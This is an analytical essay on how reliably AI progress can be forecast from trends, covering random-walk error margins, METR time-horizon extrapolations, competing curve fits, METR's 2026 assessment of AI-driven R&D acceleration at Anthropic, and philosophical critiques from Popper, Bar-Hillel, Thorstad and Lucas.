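Farmer and Lafond (2016), in *How Predictable Is Technological Progress?*, worked out how far off a Moore's-law forecast is likely to be. They treat progress as a random walk with drift, in which the logarithm of a technology's cost changes each year by a fixed amount, called the drift, plus a random shock. Shocks are permanent, so a lucky year leaves the cost lower in every later year than it would otherwise have been.

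Write y for the logarithm of the cost, μ for the drift and n for the shock, which has a standard deviation of K. Then:

y(t + 1) = y(t) + μ + n(t + 1)

The forecaster doesn't know μ, and estimates it as the average yearly change over the past m years. To forecast τ years ahead, the forecaster adds τ times that estimate to the latest value. Two things can then go wrong:

- **New shocks arrive.** There will be τ of them, each with variance K². The variances of independent shocks add up, giving K² × τ.
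- **The estimated drift is off.** Past shocks distorted it, and the average of m shocks has variance K² ÷ m. The forecast multiplies this mistake by τ, which multiplies its variance by τ², giving K² × τ² ÷ m.

Past shocks are independent of future ones, so the total is the sum of the two:

variance of the forecast error = K² × (τ + τ² ÷ m)

With a ten-year record, the variance is 1.1 K² for a forecast one year ahead. Ten years ahead it is 20 K², half from new shocks and half from the misjudged drift. Thirty years ahead it is 120 K², with three quarters from the misjudged drift, which only a longer record can reduce.

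To test the formula, Farmer and Lafond made hindcasts for 53 technologies, estimating the drift from only five yearly changes. They divided each error by the size that the formula predicted. The scaled errors followed nearly the same distribution across very different technologies and forecast distances. The simplest version of the formula somewhat underestimated the errors, because real shocks are correlated and a good year tends to follow a good year. Allowing for this correlation widened the margin by about a third at long distances and brought the formula into line with the hindcasts.

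Forecasts can be very uncertain even when the trend has been steady. The price of solar modules had fallen by about 10 percent a year for three decades, yet the method gave roughly a 5 percent chance that modules would cost more in 2030 than in 2013.

The test also makes extrapolation look somewhat more reliable than it is. Farmer and Lafond started with 66 technologies and dropped 13 that showed no clear improvement, and people rarely keep decades of records on technologies that fail early. A forecaster can't know whether a young technology will be one of the successes.

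### Ten months from a 12-hour horizon

Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic released in February 2026, had a time horizon of about 12 hours. Extending the trend ten months from there requires a doubling time, and estimates differ. METR's trend since 2019 gives about seven months. *METR’s data can’t distinguish between trajectories*, a Bayesian reanalysis posted on LessWrong in 2026, gives 4.3 months. METR's November 2026 update, which was not available in February, gives 3.6 months, according to *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026).

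| Doubling time | Doublings in ten months | Horizon in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 7 months | 1.4 | 32 hours |
| 4.3 months | 2.3 | 60 hours |
| 3.6 months | 2.8 | 82 hours |

Adding the random-walk error requires a value for K. In January 2026 Cotra forecast a horizon of 24 hours for the end of the year, with a 20th percentile of about 15 hours and an 80th percentile of about 40. That range corresponds to shocks of about 0.2 doublings a month. This figure reflects one forecaster's uncertainty, so it is only a plausible value.

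For the middle row and a record of 36 months, roughly the time since GPT-4, the standard deviation of the error is 0.2 × √(10 + 100 ÷ 36), or about 0.7 doublings. The 95 percent range around 60 hours is then about 23 to 159 hours, which includes the other two forecasts.

That calculation treats the 12-hour estimate as exact. Including METR's interval of 5.3 to 66 hours widens the forecast to roughly 12 to 300 hours. Most of the added width comes from not knowing where the trend stood in February, and a better theory of AI progress wouldn't reduce that uncertainty.

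According to Faisal, the best models in November 2026 could do tasks that take a human about one work week. That is around 40 hours, which falls between the first two rows of the table. It isn't a clean test, because METR had changed its tasks in the meantime.

### A long record or a recent one

Longer records do better under the formula, but they may include years when the drivers were different. *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (ryan_greenblatt, August 2025) put the doubling time of horizons at about 210 days historically, 185 days in 2024 and 135 days in 2025. Horizons grow 3.3-fold a year at the first rate and 6.5-fold at the last.

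In August 2025, a forecaster who used only that year's models had about eight months of data, compared with 78 months for the whole series. For a forecast one year ahead, the formula's margin is about one and a half times as wide with the shorter record. The wider margin could be worth accepting if the pace really had changed, but if 2025 was just a lucky year, the forecaster would wrongly assume the luck will continue.

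A short stretch of data almost always looks straight, so a close fit is a weak reason for choosing one period over another. A better reason to drop older data is evidence from outside the series that something changed. There is some evidence of this for AI, since in 2024 developers began training models to reason at length before answering. A forecaster can also publish the results for both periods, which at least shows readers how much the results depend on the choice.

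### Four curves that fit METR's data equally well

The random-walk formula assumes that the average growth rate stays constant. Its error margin doesn't account for the possibility that the trend follows a curve of another shape, which can matter more than noise in long-range forecasts.

*METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories* tests this directly. It uses item response theory, as Nguyen and Fithian did, and fits four paths for AI models' ability over time. If the path is linear, the time horizon grows exponentially, and if it is quadratic, the time horizon grows faster than that, with ever shorter doubling times. A power law can curve upward or downward, and a saturating path levels off. The analysis is Bayesian, so it starts with a range of plausible values for each unknown and uses the data to narrow that range. If the model is right, each 95 percent credible interval has a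 95 percent probability of containing the true value.

All four paths fit METR's results about equally well and are about equally good at predicting results left out of the fit, but their forecasts of the future differ greatly.

| Path of ability | One-month horizon: mean date (95% interval) | 125-year horizon: mean date (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|
| Linear | September 2028 (March 2028 to May 2029) | July 2032 (June 2031 to October 2033) |
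| Quadratic | November 2027 (March 2027 to October 2028) | December 2029 (July 2028 to March 2032) |
| Power law | January 2028 (May 2027 to January 2029) | June 2030 (December 2028 to January 2033) |
| Saturating | Almost never reached | Almost never reached |

The 125-year threshold comes from the AI Futures Project, which has used it as a mark for fully automated coding. Switching from the linear path to the quadratic one brings the mean date for reaching it forward by 31 months. The 95 percent interval on the linear path is 28 months wide, so a reader who saw only that interval would badly underestimate the uncertainty. The random-walk formula, with the same noise as in the worked example, gives a margin of about 27 months either way, which is still smaller than the shift. For the one-month threshold, the two paths differ by only ten months, because curves that match over the past take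 time to separate.

A METR researcher replied that the data go back to GPT-2 in 2019 and that some of the curves would fit the early years badly. The author then refitted all four to the longer series, but they still scored about the same, so including the older models didn't settle which curve to use. None of the smooth curves fit a visible kink in mid-2024 well.

According to the reanalysis, METR's 80 percent horizons are also about ten times too long, because tasks that take people equally long vary a lot in how hard they are for AI, and the hardest ones lower the average success rate. METR's researchers answered that their curve already reflects most of this variation. A statistician who works with METR built a similar Bayesian model and got 80 percent horizons about twice as long as METR's. The disagreement may come from tasks whose human times were only estimated. The statistician recalled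 hearing that, on some tasks with both estimated and measured times, only 60 percent of the estimates were within a factor of three of the measured time. The reanalysis's stricter definition of 80 percent success delays its forecasts by 20 months on the linear path and by 10 or 11 months on the quadratic, a smaller effect than switching curves.

With data this ambiguous, the choice between the curves has to rest on beliefs about what drives progress. Expecting AI to speed up AI research is a reason to prefer the quadratic curve, while expecting money or chips to run short is a reason to prefer the saturating one. An honest forecast gives the date for each curve and the probability assigned to it. Averaging the dates into one hides how much the result depends on the forecaster's choice of probabilities.

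### An S-curve already past its midpoint

Ge, Bastani and Bastani (2026), in *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?*, argue that METR's data support a plateau about as well as continued exponential growth. METR had tried an S-curve and found that its inflection point, where growth stops speeding up and starts slowing down, was far in the future. Ge and colleagues fitted an S-curve to the horizons of 15 leading models released up to November 2025 and got an inflection point of 6 June 2025. With horizons measured in minutes, their curve had a mean squared error of 27, against 340 for METR's exponential, so it typically missed by about 5 minutes instead of 18.

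Much of this difference comes from how they measured error. METR fits the logarithm of the horizon, so predicting 2 minutes for a model with a 1-minute horizon counts as much as predicting 200 minutes for one with a 100-minute horizon. Ge and colleagues fitted the horizon itself. On that scale the first mistake adds 1 to the total squared error and the second adds 10,000, so the most recent models almost entirely determine the curve. An exponential fitted to logarithms was bound to do worse on this measure. Ge and colleagues acknowledge that the two fits aren't directly comparable, and say they aimed to show how fragile the exponential forecast is.

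A logistic curve reaches half its ceiling at its inflection point, so we can roughly estimate the ceiling this one implied. tdo (2025), in *tdko's Shortform*, gives METR's horizons as 92 minutes for OpenAI's o3 and 110 minutes for xAI's Grok 4, two leading models released on either side of June 2025. Doubling those figures gives a ceiling of between three and four hours.

Later models exceeded the simple S-curve's ceiling almost at once. Claude Opus 4.5 already had a horizon of about five hours when Ge and colleagues posted their paper in February 2026, and the lower end of METR's interval for Opus 4.6 was 5.3 hours. The S-curve had fit the past data better than the exponential on its own measure of error, but its forecast was wrong within months.

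The paper's second model has held up longer. It multiplies two S-curves, one for the abilities of the base model and one for the improvement from training it to reason. Ge and colleagues prove that a product of evenly spaced S-curves can rise nearly exponentially at first and then more and more slowly, and that it levels off after the last inflection point. In their view, the exponential trend has depended on a new breakthrough arriving as the gains from each old one ran out. They estimated inflection points of November 2024 for base abilities and June 2026 for reasoning.

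Because both curves are at or past the halfway point by June 2026, this model allows less than a fourfold rise in horizons after that date. At METR's latest doubling time of 3.6 months, a fourfold rise takes just over seven months. If the trend continues into the spring of 2027, it will rule out this version too. It would not rule out the more general idea that progress needs a supply of new breakthroughs, because someone could always add a third S-curve. That idea is useful as an explanation but hard to use for forecasting, since it doesn't specify when the last breakthrough will happen.

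### titotal's critique of the *AI 2027* timelines model

Curves that speed up can go wrong too. In June 2025 titotal, a pseudonymous physicist, published *A deep critique of AI 2027's bad timeline models*. One of its main targets was a "superexponential" option in the model behind AI 2027, in which each doubling of the time horizon takes 10 percent less time than the one before.

Suppose the first doubling takes five months and each later one takes 10% less time than the one before. Infinitely many doublings would then take 5 × (1 + 0.9 + 0.81 + …) = 5 ÷ 0.1 = 50 months, so the horizon becomes infinite in just over four years. Starting from a horizon of one second instead of one hour makes little difference, because the curve passes every finite threshold before the 50 months are up. titotal objected that choosing this curve nearly guarantees an early date before any data enter the model,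 and that the authors had given little evidence for it. titotal also found that the curve fitted earlier data poorly, that the code didn't always match the written description, and that a graph the authors had shared publicly didn't show their model's real output.

Lifland, replying for the authors, accepted several of the criticisms, including the one about the graph, and revised the model, which moved its dates somewhat later. The authors kept the superexponential option. They argued that an AI able to do everything people can do could handle tasks of any length, so its horizon would be infinite, which a pure exponential never reaches. They also thought that going from one-month tasks to two-month tasks may require fewer new skills than going from one day to two. Lifland rejected titotal's conclusion that people shouldn't base important decisions on models like this one, arguing that the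 usual alternative is intuition, which is harder to check.

The argument for superexponential growth is a decent reason to think that doubling times will shrink at some point, but it doesn't show that each should be 10 percent shorter than the last, or that the shrinking had begun by 2025. A commenter in tdo's thread read the model's superexponential line as predicting an 80 percent horizon of four hours by the end of 2025, while METR's figure for one of that period's best models, apparently Claude Opus 4.5, was 42 minutes. The LessWrong reanalysis also tried a curve that reaches infinity on a definite date, and METR's data hardly changed the initial guess of that date. titotal was right that the data did not support a curve that had a large effect on the answer.

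### METR's assessment of Anthropic

Examining what drives a trend can help when the trend itself is ambiguous. The biggest recent attempt to do this is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), which investigated whether AI was already speeding up AI development. METR's staff spent eleven weeks examining Anthropic's internal data on benchmarks, training compute, staffing and AI use, and interviewed about fifteen employees.

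Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports METR's conclusion that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025. METR said it wouldn't be surprised by a figure nearer 1.3 or 3. It based the estimate on Anthropic's own version of the ECI, on which scores had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. METR guessed that AI was responsible for perhaps 80 percent of the current acceleration.

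The result also depends on the choice of curve and data. Other reasonable ways of analysing the scores gave results from 1.1 to 2.9, and including models from all developers gave 1.4. METR suggests that Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, which would exaggerate the later rise, or that its models may be less tuned to benchmarks than other companies'.

The fit also depends on whether unreleased models are included. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (RSI is recursive self-improvement, or AI building better AI), notes that the public models alone could fit a single jump when Anthropic introduced its larger Mythos models, with no change in the underlying pace, but thinks the internal models rule out that explanation. dprkay (2026), in *dprkay's Shortform*, fitted a compromise to METR's points, with a jump at Mythos followed by a slope 1.63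 times the old one, and found that it matched the data quite well.

A jump raises the level once, so a forecaster who treats it as part of the slope will count it again every year. An earlier post, *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, suggested that Anthropic may have trained a much larger model than usual, since Mythos cost about five times as much to use, and so brought forward gains that would otherwise have come later. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports evidence against this being the whole explanation: METR's researchers were confident that faster growth in training compute did not explain the acceleration.

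Outsiders can inspect the benchmark trend reasonably well, but they can't check much of the reasoning behind the 80 percent attributed to AI, so they have to take that judgement largely on trust. Anthropic had the right to redact confidential information, and METR says the company removed most of the evidence that METR found most informative. Anthropic said it did this to avoid helping its competitors. Much of the redacted evidence also had several plausible interpretations.

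### Cotra's "naive extrapolation"

The day after METR published the assessment, Cotra (2026) wrote in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* that if the acceleration compounds, "the naive extrapolation implies superintelligence within a year". Cotra did not work on the assessment or see its redacted parts.

The first step is to work out how much AI must be helping researchers. If algorithms normally supply half the growth in effective compute and training compute stays on trend, algorithmic progress has to triple for total growth to double. If they supply two thirds, it has to increase 2.5-fold. Cotra uses a range of two to three to allow for uncertainty.

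Finding better algorithms takes both researchers' labour and compute for experiments. Cotra assumes the two matter equally, so the speed of discovery is √(labour × compute). If compute stays on trend, tripling the speed requires nine times the labour, and doubling it requires four times. Faster research also uses up the easy discoveries sooner, so the speed-up needed today is even higher, perhaps tenfold. Anthropic's staff had informally reported a roughly twelvefold speed-up.

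If AI already makes researchers ten times as fast, better AI should make them faster still, which would produce better AI sooner. The effect over one year depends almost entirely on how quickly the pace of progress rises. The table starts from twice the old pace and uses hypothetical rates of increase.

| From now on, the pace of progress | Next year's progress, in years of progress at the old pace |
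|---|---|
| stays at twice the old pace | 2.0 |
| doubles every 12 months | 2.9 |
| doubles every 6 months | 4.3 |
| doubles every 3 months | 10.8 |

METR's public figures give an estimate of the starting pace. They are little help in choosing which row to use, because estimating how fast a slope is changing takes much more data than estimating the slope, and there was only a year of data after October 2025. Cotra's word "naive" is fair because the conclusion depends on the acceleration compounding, and we can't tell from the published trend whether it will.

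Tadepalli (2026, *I don't expect superintelligence in 2027*) at first largely endorsed METR's findings but then became more doubtful. One objection is that METR ruled out faster growth in training compute as the explanation, but not faster growth in compute for experiments. A company whose researchers had become more productive would want to give them more experimental compute. In Cotra's equation, doubling that compute halves the labour speed-up needed, from 4–9x to 2–4.5x.

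Tadepalli also doubts the staff's reports. He calculates that if AI really made researchers seven times as fast, Anthropic should prefer losing 98 percent of its researchers to losing its best AI models. OpenAI asked its own researchers a similar question. The median answer was that they would give up 30 percent of their team's compute, or 40 percent of its staff, to keep using the latest AI instead of GPT-5.2. Tadepalli calculates that this implies a speed-up of only about 1.3-fold. The comparison is a little unfair, because OpenAI's figure leaves out whatever help GPT-5.2 already gave, and its researchers may get less from AI than Anthropic's do. Still, the gap is large, and people are probably less likely to exaggerate when asked what they would give up than when making a quick guess at a multiple.

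Even a correct estimate of the speed-up wouldn't establish the last step. Tadepalli points out that METR studied the automation of AI research, while many sceptics expect the bottleneck to come afterwards, for example in collecting data from fields outside AI. *Updates from METR report* (Davidson, 2026) makes a similar distinction, treating the assessment as strong evidence that AI will soon automate AI research, but only moderate evidence that progress will then keep accelerating. A twofold speed-up without a shortage of compute counts against the view that such shortages slow progress immediately, though they could still slow it later.

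Lifland and colleagues, who wrote *AI 2027*, were more persuaded. They calculated from METR's figures that AI-driven acceleration was five months ahead of their scenario. In August 2026 Kokotajlo, the most bullish of the group, had given a 50 percent chance that AI would surpass human AI researchers before 2029. By November all of them thought it would probably happen in 2027. METR's estimate is good evidence that the old trend line was too slow for Anthropic. Forecasting a date in 2027 also requires an assumption about compounding, which a forecaster should state separately so that readers can reject it without rejecting the measurement.

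### How far forward can a trend go?

Kokotajlo has proposed, as a rule of thumb, that a trend may be extended as far into the future as it reaches into the past. Farmer and Lafond's formula gives this some support. When the forecast reaches as far ahead as the data reach back (τ = m), the two sources of error are the same size. Beyond that point, the error from misjudging the drift is the larger one, and the margin of error grows almost in proportion to how far ahead the forecast reaches.

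A forecaster who knows only how long a trend has lasted can also use that to estimate how long it will continue. Someone who comes across a trend at a random moment in its life is as likely to be in the first half as the second, so there is a 50 percent chance that it will last at least as long again. By the same reasoning, there is a one in three chance that it will continue for at least twice as long as it already has. A 50 percent chance that a trend will double its age is quite a weak reason to extrapolate it, and forecasters tend to notice trends that have recently been doing well rather than coming across them at random.

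The rule depends only on the forecast's length relative to the record's, but at the same ratio, longer records give more reliable forecasts. With a doubling time of 4.3 months and the noise from the worked example, extending a 93-month record by 93 months gives a standard error of about an eighth of the predicted growth, compared with about a third for extending a 12-month record by 12 months.

The rule also leaves open when the trend began. METR's series from 2019 to November 2026 would justify a forecast to the middle of 2034. The faster trend since the start of 2024 would justify one only to late 2029, and Anthropic's acceleration since October 2025 only to about October 2027. A forecaster who applies the steepest slope to the longest forecast period breaks the rule, and could easily do so without noticing.

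The rule can exclude good forecasts and allow bad ones. In 1965 Moore had about six years of data and forecast ten years ahead, further than the rule allows, and was roughly right. The American gasoline prices in Armstrong's example had risen for 19 years by 1981, so the rule would have allowed a forecast to 2000, but prices fell within a few years. The rule is a reasonable upper limit for someone who knows nothing about what drives a trend, but anyone who does know something should use that knowledge first.

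## Testing the arguments that trends cannot support predictions about AI

A forecaster can estimate most of the errors described so far, and better data would reduce them. Some critics think a trend is the wrong kind of evidence for claims about the future of AI, so better data would not help. Their arguments come from philosophy, economics and history, and several are much older than today's AI models.

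### Popper on laws and trends

The philosopher of science Karl Popper attacked long-range social prediction in *The Poverty of Historicism* (1957). He used "historicism" to mean the belief that the social sciences should predict the course of history by finding its laws or trends. Marxism was his main example.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Karl Popper* explains why Popper concluded that nobody can derive an unconditional prediction about society from a trend. A scientific prediction normally has the form "if X happens, Y will happen". Astronomers can predict an eclipse without the "if" because the laws of motion hold everywhere and the solar system is isolated, stable and repetitive. Human society has none of those properties. A social trend is also not a law, because it describes one stretch of history and lasts only as long as the conditions behind it.

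Farnam Street's *The Central Mistake of Historicism* discusses the trend Marx saw towards an ever larger stock of machinery and other means of production. Popper thought this trend would be unlikely to continue if the population were shrinking fast. He accused historicists of "a poverty of imagination" because they could not imagine conditions under which their favourite trend would disappear.

Perone (2017), in *The same old historicism, now on AI*, applied the argument to Ray Kurzweil's predictions of a technological "singularity". He objected to people presenting such predictions as science, but not to their making them. Masrani goes further in the blog post *Why longtermism isn't an idea that could save one hundred billion trillion lives*, arguing that forecasts of advanced AI differ in kind from climate forecasts. Climate forecasts, he says, rest on physical laws such as the greenhouse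 effect, while forecasts of advanced AI rest only on trends.

Masrani was answering Max Daniel, a researcher at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, who had said the two kinds of forecast differ only in degree because climate forecasts also project social trends. Daniel is right that emissions depend on such trends. No law of physics determines how much coal people will burn by 2100, so climate scientists publish a separate projection for each of several emissions paths. But Masrani is right about the other half of the calculation. We can use physics to estimate how much warming a given amount of carbon dioxide will cause, but we have no comparable way to estimate what an AI trained with a given amount of compute will be able to do.

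A forecaster doesn't need laws, though, if trends of a certain kind have a good enough record. Farmer and Lafond accept that every technology has its own history, but they found that long-term cost trends were consistent enough to forecast without knowing those histories. Several of their 53 technologies had clear breaks in trend, and the errors they measured include those caused by the breaks.

Popper's argument refutes the claim that a trend makes some level of AI inevitable. It is much weaker against a forecast that gives probabilities and names its conditions. Popper himself accepted that an explained trend lasts as long as its conditions do. AI forecasters can list money, chips and researchers as conditions, but they can't be sure that the list is complete, so they can't be sure they have explained the trend.

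### Can anyone predict the growth of knowledge?

Popper had another argument, which he considered a logical proof. In outline:

1. The growth of human knowledge strongly influences the course of history.
2. Nobody can predict by scientific methods how scientific knowledge will grow.
3. Therefore nobody can predict the course of history.

The argument depends on its second step. Someone who had predicted the theory of relativity in full in 1890 would have discovered it in 1890, so it would no longer have been future knowledge. Popper also argued more formally, using a technique he credited to the mathematician Alan Turing, that no scientific predictor, human or machine, can predict its own future results.

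Brett Hall, a podcaster who promotes the ideas of the physicist David Deutsch, has used this argument against *AI 2027*. According to the notes to his episode *ep 248 ai and philosophy of science*, that scenario and the work of Nick Bostrom and Eliezer Yudkowsky stem from a misconception about how people come up with new explanations. Deutsch thinks a truly general AI would have to create explanations as scientists do, and that nobody yet understands how people do that. If he is right, general AI depends on a discovery that nobody can describe or date.

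The usual reply is that people can forecast the rate of progress without knowing what the discoveries will be. A club chess player can confidently predict losing to Garry Kasparov without knowing what moves he will make. In 1965 Gordon Moore did not know how engineers would make the chips of 1975, but he was roughly right about how many components they would hold. METR's trend line likewise gives a date for a month-long time horizon without specifying how developers will get there.

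Mises Wire's *Popper and the Course of History* objects more directly that Popper's second step is true only by definition. If "future knowledge" means whatever people will know later but don't know now, then nobody knows any of it now. But the definition can't show how much of what people will later know is unknown now. The article compares Popper to a professor who tells students that they will get some exam questions wrong because they can't know the answers to questions whose answers they don't know. The professor hasn't shown that there are any such questions. The article accepts that history will bring discoveries nobody expected, but this conclusion comes from experience, not logic.

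Forecasting a rate of progress works best when progress is the sum of many small discoveries, because good and bad luck then tend to average out. It works badly when everything depends on one discovery. *AI 2027* contains both kinds of prediction. Its compute and benchmark forecasts for 2025 and 2026 depend on many separate improvements. In its "slowdown" ending, humanity survives because researchers find a safer way to build AI in time, and we could not predict the timing of that discovery from any past rate. If Deutsch is right that general AI needs a new theory of creativity, we could not predict the arrival of general AI that way either. Popper's logic can't settle whether Deutsch is right, because that is a question about how AI works.

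Masrani gives "we will have AGI in the next 50 years" as an example of a completely nonsensical prediction. (AGI, or artificial general intelligence, means roughly AI that matches people across most tasks.) But if nobody can predict discoveries, critics also can't say with confidence that the ones needed for AGI will take more than 50 years.

### Bar-Hillel's first-step fallacy

Yehoshua Bar-Hillel, an Israeli philosopher, worked on machine translation in the 1950s and became one of its best-known critics. He complained that once researchers had got a program to do something simple, they assumed that more work of the same kind would get them the rest of the way. The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus later popularised this as the first-step fallacy. His brother Stuart compared it to claiming that the first monkey to climb a tree was making progress towards landing on the moon. The greatest height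 reached by a monkey might rise steadily for years as monkeys found taller trees, but nobody could predict a moon landing by extending that trend.

Bar-Hillel's own record shows that the argument can be right about existing methods and wrong about later ones. In 1960 he discussed the sentence "The box was in the pen", from a story about a child looking for a toy box. People realise that "pen" means a playpen because they know that a toy box won't fit inside a writing pen. Bar-Hillel argued that a program would need something like an encyclopaedia to work this out, and that no imaginable program could do it. He was right that the hand-written rules of the time would not lead to good translation, but language models, which learn from enormous amounts of text, now handle such sentences easily.

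The logical point still holds, since success at one task never guarantees success at another. Whether it undermines forecasts from current trends depends on how surprising recent successes would be if current methods could not lead to the predicted AI. Suppose a sceptic gives a 50 percent chance that current methods lead to AI that can run a research laboratory, and thinks the next milestone has a 90 percent chance of being met if they do and a 50 percent chance if they don't. If that milestone is met, the sceptic should raise the estimate for current methods from 50 to 64 percent. After three such milestones, the estimate should be 85 percent. But if the milestone was 90 percent likely either way, the estimate should stay at 50 percent.

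AI met many milestones in 2025 and 2026 that sceptics had thought much less likely. In July 2025 models from OpenAI and Google DeepMind reached gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad, and by November 2026 the best models could do software tasks that take a person about a week. At least one critic of the trend lines has changed their mind. *Reactions to METR task length paper are insane*, a post that attacked people for justifying short timelines with straight lines on graphs, now carries a 2026 note that reads "It looks like I was wrong!"

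These successes are mostly in fields where a computer can check the answer, and models did badly when METR asked them to design evaluations. So a sceptic can still reasonably suspect that today's methods lead to AI that excels at programming and mathematics but cannot choose what research to do. That doubt is far narrower than Bar-Hillel's, and further tests of open-ended work could settle it.

### Thorstad on runaway growth

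David Thorstad, a philosopher at Vanderbilt University, grants that AI may approach human intelligence. But in *Against the singularity hypothesis* (Thorstad, 2024), he disputes the claim that self-improving AI would then quickly become orders of magnitude more intelligent than people. Ordinary exponential growth is too slow for most versions of this claim. Intelligence that doubled every two years would take 20 years to grow a thousandfold. In one of Bostrom's models, it doubles in 7.5 months, grows a thousandfold by 17.9 months and becomes infinite at 18 months.

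Thorstad argues that such a strong claim needs equally strong evidence. He gives several reasons to expect growth to slow instead, and argues that the main published defences don't overcome them. He therefore thinks people should give the claim a low probability. He also points out that accelerating trends have misled people before. A well-known model from 1960 extended the growth of world population and predicted an infinite population on Friday 13 November 2026. When that day passed, about eight billion people were alive.

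One reason to expect a slowdown is that good ideas get harder to find as researchers use up the easy ones. Thorstad notes that US approvals of new drugs per billion dollars of research fell from over 40 in the 1950s to less than one in the 2000s. Chip companies had to make up for an 18-fold fall in research productivity to keep Moore's law going from 1971 to 2014.

AI progress can speed up despite diminishing returns to research, because AI can itself do research. Suppose each doubling of AI's ability takes 1.5 times as much research as the last, but also makes AI twice as productive a researcher. The next doubling then takes 1.5 ÷ 2, or 0.75, times as long, so growth speeds up. If each doubling instead takes three times as much research, the next one takes 1.5 times as long, so growth slows down.

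The chip figures give some support to the case for runaway growth. At one doubling every two years, chip density doubled about 21 times between 1971 and 2014. The research needed for each doubling rose 18-fold over that period, or about 15 percent per doubling. If AI research got harder at that rate, growth would speed up as long as each doubling made AI more than 15 percent better at research. The drug figures suggest that research can get harder much faster than that, and nobody knows which field AI research will resemble.

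Bottlenecks could also limit the effect of better AI researchers. However much AI speeds up nine tenths of a process, if the other tenth takes as long as before, the whole process becomes at most ten times faster. This is a serious objection to infinite growth in 18 months. It is a weaker objection to rapid progress over the next few years, since progress at ten times the normal rate would still fit a decade's work into one year. Similarly, the physical limits Thorstad points to, such as transistors only about ten times as wide as an atom, mean that growth must end at some point, but that could be before or after AI far surpasses people.

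Thorstad also argues that intelligence grows much more slowly than the computing power behind it. Studies of chess, Go, protein folding and weather prediction found that exponential increases in computing power brought only linear gains in performance. Between 1972 and 2022 the number of transistors on the best chips rose about 33-million-fold, but few people would say computers became 33 million times more intelligent.

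Whether a gain counts as linear or exponential can depend on the scale. Elo points measure players' strength in chess and Go, and every 400 extra points multiplies the odds of beating a given opponent by ten, so a steady gain in points is an exponential gain in odds. Similarly, in Ho and colleagues' formula for language models, a steady rise in capability score corresponds to an exponential rise in time horizon. Thorstad invited his opponents to produce a plausible measure of performance that grows exponentially, and METR published one ten months later. That measure does not fully meet his challenge, because doubling a task's length does not raise its difficulty by a fixed amount. He is right that anyone who predicts a thousandfold rise in intelligence should say what would rise a thousandfold and what an AI at that level could do.

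Thorstad devotes much of the paper to how little evidence earlier philosophers offered for sustained acceleration. David Chalmers argued that an increase in intelligence always brings at least a proportionate increase in the ability to design intelligent systems. He cited Turing, who was perhaps somewhat better at design than the average person but produced the computer, while the average person would have produced nothing important. Thorstad replies that this is a single case from the beginning of computing, when the easy discoveries were still available. It can't show that returns will stay high through many rounds of improvement.

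METR's estimate that Anthropic is improving its models about twice as fast as before is better than the earlier evidence because it comes from actual data. It is a good reason to think that AI can speed up its own development, but it too describes only one point on the curve. Cotra's "naive extrapolation" to superintelligence within a year requires the acceleration to compound, a step that Thorstad says people have not supported. His argument has little force against forecasts that only require AI to match human researchers or to keep improving at its present pace.

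### The Lucas critique

The economist Robert Lucas argued in 1976 that a relationship estimated from past data can break down when the government changes policy, because people change their behaviour in response. The classic example is the Phillips curve, the observation that unemployment tended to be low when inflation was high.

Suppose that unemployment, in percent, equals 5 − 0.5 × (actual inflation − expected inflation). Surprise inflation lowers unemployment because prices rise before wages do, so hiring becomes more profitable. If people have long expected 2 percent inflation, the data will show 5 percent unemployment in years with 2 percent inflation and 3 percent unemployment in years with 6 percent. A government might conclude that it can keep unemployment at 3 percent by accepting 6 percent inflation permanently. But people soon come to expect 6 percent, and unemployment returns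 to 5 percent while inflation stays at 6. The data were accurate, but they came from a period when people expected 2 percent inflation, and the new policy changed that expectation.

AI trends also come from decisions. Training compute grew quickly while investors expected large returns and few laws limited the size of training runs. Suppose governments agreed to freeze training compute at its current level. If algorithms supply half the growth in effective compute, as in one of Cotra's calculations, a forecaster might halve the rate of progress. A time horizon that had doubled every 4.3 months would then double every 8.6, and would take 18 months instead of nine to grow from 40 hours to 167.

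Lucas's argument implies that this corrected forecast would probably also be wrong, because it assumes that everyone otherwise carries on as before. Developers who could not use more training compute might move researchers into work on algorithms, or have models do more computation for each answer, and progress would then slow less than expected. Or investors might lose interest, and progress would slow more. Data from years without a freeze can't show which effect would be larger. This problem affects Lifland's chart of time horizon against effective compute somewhat less, because the chart doesn't assume that compute keeps growing, but a change in how developers use their compute could shift that relationship too.

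Lucas accepted that models built on past relationships could forecast well in the short run. He objected to using them to judge new policies, so his critique mostly does not apply to a forecast for next year when no large policy change is likely. Farmer and Lafond's results are also somewhat reassuring, because governments changed their policies many times over the decades covered by the data, and trends remained useful on average. But an average over ordinary policy changes is weak evidence about the effect of a deliberate halt. Replacing the trend with expert judgement is not obviously safer. Farmer and Lafond report that, for several decades, forecasts of the cost of nuclear power in the United States were too low by a factor of about three.

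Economists responded to Lucas by trying to model people's aims and constraints, which a new policy is less likely to alter. An equivalent model for AI would have to predict how a handful of companies and governments react to one another, and there is little data for that. A simpler precaution is to publish conditional forecasts, which state what would follow from a named action or event. A forecaster could give one date if current rules continue and another, with a much wider margin of error, if governments limit training runs.

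### Fisher and Severini's historical argument

In *Making AI Inevitable* (Fisher and Severini, 2025), Mark Fisher and John Severini, who study politics at Georgetown University, argue that technical knowledge can't settle the dispute over whether AI will transform society. They divide the participants into "transformationalists", who consider a transformation inevitable (strong) or likely (weak), and "skeptics". The two camps, they say, disagree about whether intelligence can exist outside biology, how far ahead anyone can sensibly predict, and what path technology follows in the long run. Knowing how today's models work does not answer these questions. They conclude that the disagreement is largely philosophical and historical, and that computer scientists should not be the only people who count as experts on it.

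People were extrapolating accelerating progress long before computers existed. In 1904 the American historian Henry Adams extrapolated from the doubling of coal extraction to a general "Law of Acceleration". He later predicted that progress would resemble "a straight line to infinity" by 2025 at the latest. Kurzweil argues that each technology follows an S-curve and eventually levels off, but a new one takes over as the old one slows, so overall progress remains exponential.

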